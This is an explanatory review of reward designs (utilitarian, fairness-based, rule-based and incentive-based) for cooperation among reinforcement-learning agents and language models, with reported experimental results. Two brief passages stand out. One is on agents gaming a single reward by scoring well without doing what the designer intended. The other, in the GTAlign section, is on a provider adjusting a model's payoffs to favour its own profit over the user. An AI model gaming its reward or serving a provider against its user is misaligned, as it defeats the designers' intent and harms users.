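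Willis and colleagues consider a binding contract under which selfish agents hand over part of what they earn. A designer can instead use the same shares as an intrinsic reward, which leaves the payoffs unchanged. The difference matters when the players' payoffs are unequal. If one player's payoffs in the 3, 0, 4, 1 game are about three times as large as the other's, mutual cooperation gives the two players 9 and 3. Neither can keep more than half of its payoff without weakening the incentive to cooperate, and after the transfers both can end up with 6. The richer player might well call that unfair. With an intrinsic reward, both would cooperate and still receive 9 and 3.

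The contract also requires a currency that all agents value equally, and sometimes an agent has no reason to sign. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to volunteer can defect and collect 5 points without sharing anything. An intrinsic reward doesn't require the agents' agreement, but the designer has to control the agents.

### Estimating the share in longer games

Two-by-two tables leave out much of what makes cooperation hard, including delayed consequences and partial cooperation. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their actions change the state of the world. These games have no payoff table, so Willis et al. estimated s* by training agents.

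The experiments used games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and a patch never recovers if the agents strip it bare. In Clean Up, seven agents also collect apples, but the apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no points by itself.

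The researchers first trained selfish agents, adding them to the game one at a time. They then lowered s in stages, with 9,000 episodes of training at each stage, and repeated the process with five random seeds. Their estimate of s* is the largest s at which the agents' total was not statistically worse than the best total at any stage. This is a demanding test because the agents start out selfish and have to abandon habits they have already learned.

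| Game | Estimated s* | Equivalent weight on each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

In Commons Harvest the average total rose abruptly, from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up it rose more gently, from 4,173 at s = 0.29 to 4,613 at s = 0.25. With full utilitarian weight, s would be 1/7, or about 0.14. The agents therefore did not need to value another agent's apple at more than half of their own.

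A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, although its rules suggest one. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which benefit only the eater, or other kinds that benefit the group. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. In groups that mixed cooperative and selfish agents, the total was highest with one defector, and agents generally earned more for themselves by cooperating. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats the shared kind benefits later when others eat it too. A designer who assumed a dilemma from the rules would have added altruism unnecessarily.

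Willis and colleagues also trained new agents at fixed values of s, starting from agents that had only played alone. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, agents trained at s* did better than agents trained on the total. The utilitarian agents would have earned more reward by behaving like the others, so the difference must come from learning. The researchers suggest that a larger personal stake helps an agent recognise the effect of its own actions and makes it less likely to leave the work to others.

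All these estimates depend on what the learning algorithm can achieve. In Commons Harvest, seven agents collected less at every level of sharing than a single agent collected alone. With nearly equal sharing, all seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six stood in an empty corner. An s* of 0.29 is therefore the share at which these agents did best, but their best result was well short of the best possible one.

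### Social Value Orientation

Social psychologists measured something like w in people long before it appeared in reward functions. They call it Social Value Orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. They often express it as an angle whose tangent is w. A selfish person is at 0°, a person who weighs both outcomes equally is at 45°, and someone who cares only about others is at 90°. The threshold weights of 1/3 and 1/2 correspond to about 18° and 27°.

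Kevin McKee and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They gave agents an intrinsic motivation to prefer particular divisions of reward between themselves and others. Altruistic populations earned more in total but divided the reward less equally. According to Willis and colleagues, McKee's team also found some evidence that payoffs were more equal in populations with varied orientations.

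A weighted sum of payoffs permits a high total with low equality. If w = 1, an agent is indifferent between both agents getting five apples each and one of them getting all ten. If w is lower, it prefers to have all ten itself. The agent needs an extra term in its reward to care about how equal the split is.

### Penalising unequal payoffs

The best-known version of that term comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. In 2018, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. For a single round, the reward is

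r_i = u_i − [a / (n − 1)] Σ max(u_j − u_i, 0) − [b / (n − 1)] Σ max(u_i − u_j, 0)

where each sum runs over all the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others have more than the agent, and the second when the agent has more than others. The researchers informally call them envy and guilt, although both are only terms in a formula.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 points while its partner gets 1. Its reward is then 4 − 3b. Cooperating would give it a reward of 3, which is better if b is greater than 1/3. Against a defector, it gets 1 − 3a for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it defects whatever the size of a. Guilt this strong therefore turns the game into a kind of Stag Hunt. A defector cannot keep exploiting such an agent the way selfish agents exploited utilitarian ones in the 2023 experiment. But two such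 agents can also remain in mutual defection, with low but equal payoffs.

In longer games, agents earn points at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues therefore had each agent compare running totals in which rewards count for less as they get older. They tested groups of five in Cleanup and Harvest, earlier games with much the same dilemmas as Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Agents could also fine one another. Selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

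In Cleanup, guilt led two of the five agents to regularly clean large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high total reward. Envy did not have this effect, because fining an agent that stays in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive to it.

The effects were reversed in Harvest, where guilt helped only a little and envy helped a great deal, even when just one of the five agents had it. That agent fined others for taking too many apples, and the orchard survived. But the fines used up a large part of what the group had gained in apples.

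Timing seems to explain much of the benefit. An agent that strips a patch of apples earns points at once, but the loss from the bare patch comes much later. A penalty for being ahead arrives while the agent is still overharvesting. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. So even a designer who cares only about the total has a reason to use a fairness term.

The method has its own drawbacks. Guilt raised cooperation only when most of the group had it, and the researchers describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable. The designer also has to set two penalties and decide which agents get them. The best results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05, which could not have been derived from the rules of the games. These values also can't be compared directly with the 1/3 above, because the penalties apply at every step to running totals.

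### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put both ideas into one reward. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but carries the heading of a 2022 conference, and it compares its method mainly with work from 2018, so it is probably not as recent as its posting date suggests. For two agents, the reward is

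r = [s V_own^ρ + (1 − s) V_other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where V stands for an agent's discounted future payoffs, s is the weight on the agent's own, and ρ sets the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, the lower of the two values counts for more, until only the lower one counts. Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the setting that ignores inequality, but by their own formula that setting is ρ = 1.

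For example, when s = 1/2, payoffs of 9 and 1 are worth 5 at ρ = 1, the same as payoffs of 5 and 5. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and the value of the unequal pair falls to 3. At the lowest values of ρ, the unequal pair is worth 1.

The main experiment used Cleanup with two agents and a cleaning tool that failed half the time. The researchers ran each method ten times. For their own method, they chose s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 after a preliminary search. Their equality score runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

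| Reward | Total per step | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Utilitarian | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

The utilitarian pairs cleaned almost as much as the pairs with the combined reward, but one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples. The utilitarian pairs also produced fewer apples for the same amount of cleaning.

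The utilitarian agents would have received a higher reward at a total of 0.31 than at 0.18, so this result is not evidence against the total as a goal. It shows that two agents can fail to learn behaviour that would earn them more reward. That is still a serious problem for training agents on the total, and it matches what happened in Commons Harvest and Clean Up.

The result gives less support to the idea that agents should keep a larger stake in their own payoffs. With s = 0.3, an agent weights the other agent's payoff about 2.3 times as heavily as its own (0.7 / 0.3). If ρ were 1, it would give up 2 points to give its partner 1. In contrast, the 2025 experiments with seven agents supported weights of half or less. The two studies differ in group size, learning algorithm and treatment of fairness, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

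Further runs in Cleanup tested the two parts of the reward separately. Lowering s made the agents clean more, but at very low values the rewards became highly unequal. Lowering ρ left the amount of cleaning about the same and divided both the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest, the combined reward produced a total of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the utilitarian reward. That comparison is based on one random seed, and equality was at least 0.88 with every method, so there was little room to improve fairness.

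### The geometric mean of a user's and a model's payoffs

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a fairness-sensitive reward to a language model and its user. It treats a conversation as a game in which the user can ask a vague or a detailed question, and the model can answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a question. In the paper's example, a vague question with a direct answer earns each side 1 point, while a detailed question with an answer and a follow-up question earns each side 3. The model learns to write out a table of such payoffs before it replies and to choose the actions with the best joint result.

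The training reward combines the user's payoff U and the model's payoff L in a geometric mean:

W = √(U × L)

If U is 0.9 and L is 0.1, W is 0.3. If both are 0.5, W is 0.5, although U and L have the same sum in both cases. If either payoff is zero, W is zero, so training cannot raise the reward by ignoring one payoff entirely.

Half of U is the quality of the answer, and the other half depends on how short the reply is and how little reasoning the user has to wait for. L weights answer quality at 0.4, length at 0.2, and whether the model reasons in the required format and builds a sensible payoff table at 0.4. L is therefore a set of goals that the designers gave the model, and it overlaps with U, so balancing the two is quite different from settling a conflict between two people.

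Zhu and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on four kinds of task, using either W, U alone, L alone or an equally weighted sum. Training on W gave the highest "social welfare" on all four. That measure is W itself, however, so the comparison favours the model that trained on it. Adding up the average values of U and L reported in the paper gives a fairer test of whether the plain sum suffers:

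| Task | Sum of U and L after training on W | Sum after training on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Writing | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Ambiguous questions | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Safety | 1.45 | 1.42 |

The model trained on the geometric mean did better even on the plain sum, although most of the differences are small. As with the agents in Cleanup, a reward that differs from the total led to a higher total. In the same paper, people rated the model's answers 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only on example answers. The raters did not see answers from the model trained on the sum, so their scores don't show which way of combining payoffs is better.

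One clear advantage of the geometric mean over a sum is that the designer doesn't need a common unit for the two payoffs. Doubling every value of L raises W by the same factor for every answer, so the ranking stays the same, whereas a sum would give the model's payoff more weight. The choice of zero point does matter, however. Payoffs of 0.4 and 0.4 beat payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, but adding 1 to L, the second payoff in each pair, reverses the order.

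It also conflicts with the Pareto principle for prospects, one of Harsanyi's premises. If a fair coin toss decides which side gets 1 and which gets 0, each side's expected payoff is 0.5, but W is 0 however the coin lands. A guaranteed 0.4 for each side has a W of 0.4, so training would favour it even though both sides' expected payoffs are lower.

Whoever sets the payoffs also has much control over the result. Zhu and colleagues show that a company can pause the model after it has written its payoff table, subtract a charge for long answers from the user's payoffs, and let it continue. In their example, the model then answers directly instead of asking a clarifying question, which suits customers who pay by the word. They acknowledge that a provider could use the same method to favour its own profits over the user's interests, but argue that outsiders can at least check a written table.

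## The case for rewarding rule-following

The total, the weighted sum and the fairness terms are all calculated from payoffs, but a designer can instead reward an agent for the kind of act it performs, regardless of the payoffs that follow. This borrows from deontology, the moral theories that judge an act by whether it conforms to a duty or norm. The deontological and kindness agents in the 2023 experiment learned from such rewards. Later experiments with language models tested whether a moral policy learned in one setting carries over to others.

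### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

The deontological reward for agent i, playing with agent j in round t, is

r_i = −ξ if i defects in round t and j cooperated in round t − 1

r_i = 0 otherwise

where ξ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The best an agent can do is 0, which it gets by never breaking the rule.

One argument for rewarding rule-following is that it requires little information. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) notes that the rule requires only a memory of the partner's last move. The utilitarian reward requires every agent's payoff or a reliable estimate of it. Two firms' negotiating agents, for example, can see each other's offers but probably not each other's profits.

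The other argument is that the rule protects individuals from being sacrificed to raise the total utility. In a game of Chicken with R = 2, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, mutual cooperation gives a total of 4, but the total is 5 if only one player defects. A utilitarian agent that expects its partner to cooperate should therefore defect, which lowers the partner's payoff from 2 to 1 and raises its own from 2 to 4. The deontological reward penalises that defection if the partner cooperated in the previous round, however much the agent stands to gain.

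The rule penalizes only defection against a partner who has cooperated. After a partner has defected, cooperating and defecting both earn 0, so an agent that always cooperates earns the same reward as one that retaliates. An agent that can choose its partners can also avoid the penalty by seeking out defectors.

### Training a language model on the rule and on the total

Tennant's team tested both rewards on the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open language model. They chose a small model because many agents on personal devices are likely to use one.

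The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Each prompt contained the payoff table, both players' previous moves, and the question of which action would achieve the highest possible score. The researchers called the actions "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the model could not simply repeat textbook answers. The question was the same under every reward, so a model trained with a moral reward had to learn to act against the most natural reading of its instructions.

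There were four main rewards. The fourth combined the model's own payoff with the deontological penalty, which the researchers set at 3. If the partner cooperated in the previous round, the rewards were:

| Model's move, partner's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological | Own payoff with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
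| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

If the partner defected in the previous round, the deontological reward was 0 in every row, so the combined reward was the model's own payoff. Any answer other than one of the two action names earned −6.

The researchers trained the model with proximal policy optimization, which makes well-rewarded answers more probable in small steps. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour so that it would still produce coherent text. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of three or five games each, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. The model played mainly against a second language model that was learning at the same time and against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. The researchers also tried opponents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random.

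Against tit-for-tat, the selfish model learned to defect. Steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round, while steady defection earns only 1, so it had not learned to take later rounds into account. This was probably because its reward for each answer was only that round's payoff. The deontological model quickly stopped defecting against cooperators. It also came to cooperate in general, which its reward did not require. The utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation too, though more slowly. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often across the five runs, but it learned not to defect against a cooperator.

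When two language models trained together, the selfish and deontological results were much the same, but the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

The researchers also tried to reverse selfish training by training the model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose under both moral rewards, but not to the level that 1,000 episodes of moral training had produced. But in later tests, these models played much like those with no selfish training. This matters to anyone who wants to correct an existing model instead of building a new one.

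It remains unclear whether training was necessary. Tennant and colleagues also tried telling the untrained model to follow one moral theory or the other, but it could not reliably produce a valid action name with or without that instruction.

### Raising the total or repeating an action

A model that learned to raise the total should change its behaviour when a different action raises it. To test this, the researchers gave the trained models four new games, renamed the actions "action3" and "action4", and had an opponent move at random. The games were Stag Hunt, the version of Chicken described above, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. In Defective Coordination, both players get 4 if they both choose the second action, 1 if both choose the first, and nothing if they differ. In these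 last two games, "cooperate" is just a label for the first action.

The payoffs imply the following totals. The last two columns are averages against a partner that cooperates half the time.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
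| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The researchers measured regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the reward the model received. By its own standard, the deontological model had very little regret in every game. The utilitarian model had less regret by the utilitarian standard than the other models in most games, but its regret was higher in the Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and highest in Defective Coordination. It almost always cooperated, regardless of the payoffs or its partner's last move.

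As the table shows, always cooperating is the best policy against a random partner in three of the games and ties for best in Bach or Stravinsky, so those four games can't distinguish a model that raises the total from one that repeats the action it learned. Even a perfect maximiser would average only 5.5 out of 8 in the Stag Hunt with a random partner, so some of the regret was also unavoidable.

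Defective Coordination is the only game that can distinguish the two possibilities, and there the model kept choosing the action with an average total of 1 instead of the one with an average total of 4. Most plausibly, it learned to choose the action that raised the total in training, which is one explanation Tennant's team offer. They also suggest that the model could not take its partner's previous move into account, but a random partner's last move doesn't predict its next one, so ignoring it should have done no harm. A model that expected its partner to cooperate more than 80% of the time would also have reason to cooperate here, so this game alone can't show which explanation is right.

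The comparison with the deontological model is uneven. The researchers applied the rule to the action labels, and the first action was always "cooperate", so a model could obey the rule in a new game without reading the new payoffs. The utilitarian model did as well by the deontological standard as the model trained on the rule, simply because it always cooperated. The deontological model's responses to its partner are better evidence that it had learned something more specific. In the new games, it mostly defected after its partner defected and almost never after its partner cooperated.

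Further tests showed that the models' choices depended heavily on the names and positions of the actions. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models tended to keep choosing the names they had learned, which made the selfish model look moral and the moral models look worse. Reversing both the rows and columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, but smaller changes to the order made little difference. Describing the payoffs in sentences also made little difference. When the prompt instead described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no numbers, the models' choices were closer to random, though the moral models still leaned towards cooperation.

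### Learning a theory's verdicts

The utilitarian target transferred better in a study that used written dilemmas. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, started with 680 two-option scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and used its choices as the correct answers for each theory. In one scenario, a wounded enemy combatant will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, while the answer under both other theories was to refuse.

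They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on one theory each. An answer that matched the theory earned 3 points, a clear answer that did not match lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model could also earn up to 2 points for using the theory's vocabulary in its reasoning. Even with the full bonus, an answer that did not match the theory scored lower than a matching answer with no bonus.

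Training used 119 scenarios on which the theories disagreed, and testing used 50 others:

| Target theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores convert the model's agreement with each theory into shares that add up to 1, which can magnify differences. They are not percentages of correct answers. An and Du also reported the best score reached on the test scenarios at any point in training, which inflates the results. The deontological score, for example, peaked halfway through training and then fell.

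The order of the options may have made the utilitarian answers easier to predict. The second action was the utilitarian answer in 41% of all 680 scenarios and the deontological answer in 25%. This gap can only come from the 171 scenarios on which the theories disagreed, so the second action must have been the utilitarian answer in at least 64% of those. If the options always appeared in the same order, a model could have matched many utilitarian answers without weighing any consequences.

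The "utilitarian" copy in this study earned its reward for choosing an action that another model had labelled utilitarian. That makes its training closer in form to the deontological reward than to a sum of payoffs, which the study used for neither target. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can learn a theory's verdicts than that it can learn to maximise welfare.

### How would I fare if others did the same?

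A rule about named actions requires somebody to decide what counts as a betrayal. In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described a moral preference that takes its guidance from the payoffs instead. They called an agent with this preference *homo moralis*. For a simple two-player game, it values an action x at

(1 − κ) u(x, y) + κ u(x, x)

where u(x, y) is the agent's own payoff if it chooses x and its partner chooses y. The second term is what the agent would get if its partner also chose x. The weight κ runs from 0, for a selfish agent, to 1, for an agent that only asks how it would fare if others did the same. The philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a related test, that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to adopt. Rule utilitarians also ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule, but they count everyone's utility, whereas *homo moralis*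 counts only its own.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Gemma 2 played, *homo moralis* values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting at 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ. Cooperating is at least as good when κ is 1/3 or more, and the threshold against a defector is the same. A mixed reward needs the same weight on the partner's payoff in that game. In other games the two approaches differ. With κ = 1, *homo moralis* cooperates in the Chicken game above, because it would get 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a utilitarian agent would exploit a cooperating partner. In Defective Coordination, *homo moralis* chooses the second action, which the deontological rule penalises if the partner chose the first in the previous round.

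Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o, a much larger model than Gemma 2, to act on this preference. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating worked answers instead of exploring for reward. They generated 400 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move, and trained one copy of the model on the best strategy for κ = 1/2 in each. They trained another copy on 400 answers that were best for a selfish player.

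The models played under six sets of payoffs, with 50 sessions for each. The original GPT-4o returned a partner's cooperation 98% of the time and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. The selfish version never returned it. The *homo moralis* version returned it every time in five of the sets, but only 32% of the time in the sixth, where T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10.

The formula helps to explain this exception. If everyone returned cooperation, each player would get 45. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 50, because a player is equally likely to move first or second. In the other five sets, returning cooperation gives the better average. But in one of those five, where R was 55, the model always cooperated even though the formula with κ = 1/2 still favours defecting, given the model's stated beliefs about its partners.

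The effects outside these games are harder to attribute to the formula. Lu and colleagues asked the models how likely they would be, on a scale of 0 to 100, to buy a self-driving car that minimises deaths even if that means sacrificing its passengers. The selfish version answered 20 when a family member was on board and 87.5 when a co-worker was. The original GPT-4o had already answered 66 and 71, so the formula may explain little of the apparent impartiality of the *homo moralis* version, which answered about 66 and 67.

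In another test, two copies of a model set prices as competing sellers. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 1.93. When the prompt encouraged competition, the *homo moralis* sellers charged less than 1.47, and the researchers suggest that moral preferences could reduce collusion. But a seller following the formula should move towards 1.93, because it would consider how it would fare if its rival charged the same price, and the formula leaves out the customers' losses. The model seems to have learned something other than the formula, perhaps a general tendency towards moderate behaviour. The pricing result is tentative because there were only three runs of 300 rounds for each prompt.

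### Moral judgement in groups of models

Someone who wants a firm rule against harming one person to raise total utility has a further reason to worry when models work together. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models standard moral dilemmas. Each model first worked alone, rating the harmful but welfare-maximising act from 1 to 7. Copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma in pairs or threes for six rounds, tried to agree, and gave their final ratings privately.

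In personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, all six models rated the harmful act as more acceptable after a discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Human groups also become more accepting of such harm.

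It is less clear that the groups became more concerned with total welfare. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to endorse direct harm. The paper also reports that groups were more impartial overall, but its estimates for individual models show a significant decrease in three and no significant increase in any. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes. A general loosening of moral norms would explain much of this.

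The models in this study were not specially trained to maximize total utility or to follow a rule, and they gave ratings without acting on them. The results still give designers a reason to test agents in groups as well as alone. Keshmirian and colleagues did not test whether a model trained to follow a rule would keep to it through a discussion, which is what a defender of rule-based rewards would most want to know.

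### When the rule is too narrow

A narrow rule can also lead to bad outcomes when every agent obeys it. Two deontological agents that defect against each other in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating, but they never incur a penalty, so their reward gives them no reason to stop. A utilitarian agent in the same position would raise its reward from 2 to 4 by cooperating.

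In Defective Coordination, the rule can prevent an improvement. Suppose both players have been choosing the first action and getting 1 point each. If they both switched to the second, they would get 4 each, but both would incur the penalty. Utilitarian agents might also fail to switch, because a lone switch lowers the total to 0, but they would at least get a higher reward for switching together.

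The rule's effect in Chicken depends on how the players start. Players that take turns defecting average 2.5 points a round each, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. Once they are taking turns, the rule allows them to continue, because each defects only after the other has defected. But two players that begin by cooperating can't start taking turns without a penalty.

A designer could add an exception for cases where both players would gain. But the agent would then need to know its partner's payoffs, and the rule would lose one of its main advantages over rewarding total utility.

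Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to rules more broadly. Designers have to write rules in advance, so they tend to fail in ambiguous or changing situations, and an agent can follow them without acquiring lasting habits. They also object to a single reward such as the total, because it compresses several values into one number. This hides the trade-offs between those values and encourages agents to find ways of scoring well without doing what the designer wanted.

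They propose training for virtues, which they understand as stable dispositions such as honesty and fairness. An honest agent should remain honest when its partner changes or when lying begins to pay, so they would test agents by swapping partners and reversing incentives. Among the methods they suggest are learning from the example of other agents and keeping a separate score for each value. Another is to give the agent a template of virtuous behaviour and train it to maximise

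J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is its expected reward, L measures how far its behaviour departs from the template, and λ sets how much that matters. In an earlier experiment with a simple role-playing game, a larger λ made an agent choose the honest action more often.

The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and its proposals still have the problems it identifies. Someone still has to write the template and decide which behaviour is virtuous. Ghasemi and Crowley also keep fixed rules for safety limits that an agent must never cross. Their system would choose between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one only within those limits. They acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning may force all ethical guidance back into a single reward, and the template formula does this, since the agent still maximises one number.

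## The case for self-interested agents and better incentives

A utilitarian reward, a fairness term and a penalty for breaking a rule all require someone to set every agent's reward, which nobody can do when the agents belong to different owners. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore ruled out training all agents on one global reward, because it "may not be adopted by self-interested parties" and is hard to scale to large populations. On this view, agents with different owners will cooperate only if cooperation benefits each of them.

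This argument is about adoption, so it can hold even if utilitarian agents would reach the best outcome if everyone used them. A firm would still have reason to refuse a utilitarian reward if its warehouse robot kept giving way to a competitor's. One way to change that incentive is to use the contracts Willis and colleagues studied, under which agents hand over part of their payoffs. Other designers have tried withdrawing cooperation from defectors, rewarding cooperation, anticipating how partners learn, and publishing reputations.

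### Withdrawing cooperation

Tit-for-tat makes cooperation worthwhile in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who defects against it faces defection in the next round. It is hard to apply in longer games, where no single move is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) built an agent that instead looks at how much its partner gains.

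Before meeting a partner, the agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. It learns a defecting policy by training both copies on their own payoffs, and a cooperative policy by training both on the sum of their payoffs. The cooperative policy is therefore that of a utilitarian agent, but the agent follows it only on certain conditions:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, it estimates the partner's gain by simulating the rest of the game many times, half with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one.
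2. It adds these gains to a running balance.
3. If the balance passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for k turns. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.
4. It then resets the balance and returns to cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Tennant and colleagues, a partner that defects once against a cooperator gets 4 points instead of 3, but then gets 2 instead of 3 for each turn of mutual defection. If α is 1.5 and there is no discounting, the agent defects for two turns, which leaves the partner 1 point worse off than if it had never defected.

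The researchers tested the agent in Coins, a game on a five-by-five grid. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2. They played 1,000 games for each pairing:

| Agent | Payoff with its own kind | Payoff against a defector, compared with a defector's | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
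| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Withdraws cooperation | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Two agents of the type that withdrew cooperation did almost as well together as two unconditional cooperators, and this was the only type whose partners did better by cooperating. The pattern was similar in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against each type in Coins, the new agent learned to cooperate only with the type that withdrew cooperation.

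The agent benefited from measuring gains instead of comparing moves. Another agent, which compared moves, defected permanently as soon as its partner made a move that its own cooperative policy would not have made. It earned only 2 points when paired with agents of its own type, because it treated harmless differences as defections.

The agent has to know a partner's payoffs to estimate the partner's gain, and the same requirement makes the utilitarian reward hard to use between firms. Reciprocity also requires both sides to have something to withhold. Suppose only one firm's robot ever has room to reverse, and it loses 5 seconds each time to save the other firm's robot 20. The second firm never does anything for the first, so it has no cooperation to withdraw if the first stops reversing. Both firms would be better off if the second paid the first an amount worth between 5 and 20 seconds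 for each reversal.

### Paying others to cooperate

Yang and colleagues developed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which agents learn to reward each other this way. In the two-player version of their example game, Escape Room, one agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. The agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point, so the best total is 9. A selfish agent has no reason to pull the lever unless its partner offers it more than 1 point.

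Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this if giving a reward is just another action. The giver bears the cost at once, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes. LIO therefore trains a separate incentive function, which uses what the giver observes and what the others do to set a reward for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

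1. The agents play an episode. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus any gifts from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy using that reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own payoff in the new episode, minus the cost of its gifts in the first one.

Write η_i for the parameters of giver i's incentive function, θ_j for the policy of recipient j after its update, and J_i for the giver's payoff in the new episode. Leaving out the cost of gifts, the giver adjusts η_i in the direction of

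Σ_{j≠i} (∂θ_j / ∂η_i) × (∂J_i / ∂θ_j)

The first factor is the gift's effect on what the recipient learns, and the second is the effect of that learning on the giver's payoff. If a larger gift makes the recipient pull the lever more often, and this helps the giver, the gift grows until the giver loses more than it gains from giving.

Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best total in Escape Room with both two and three players. Ordinary selfish agents ended with negative totals, and agents that treated giving rewards as an ordinary action succeeded only sometimes. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total approached that of a centrally controlled pair trained on the sum of payoffs.

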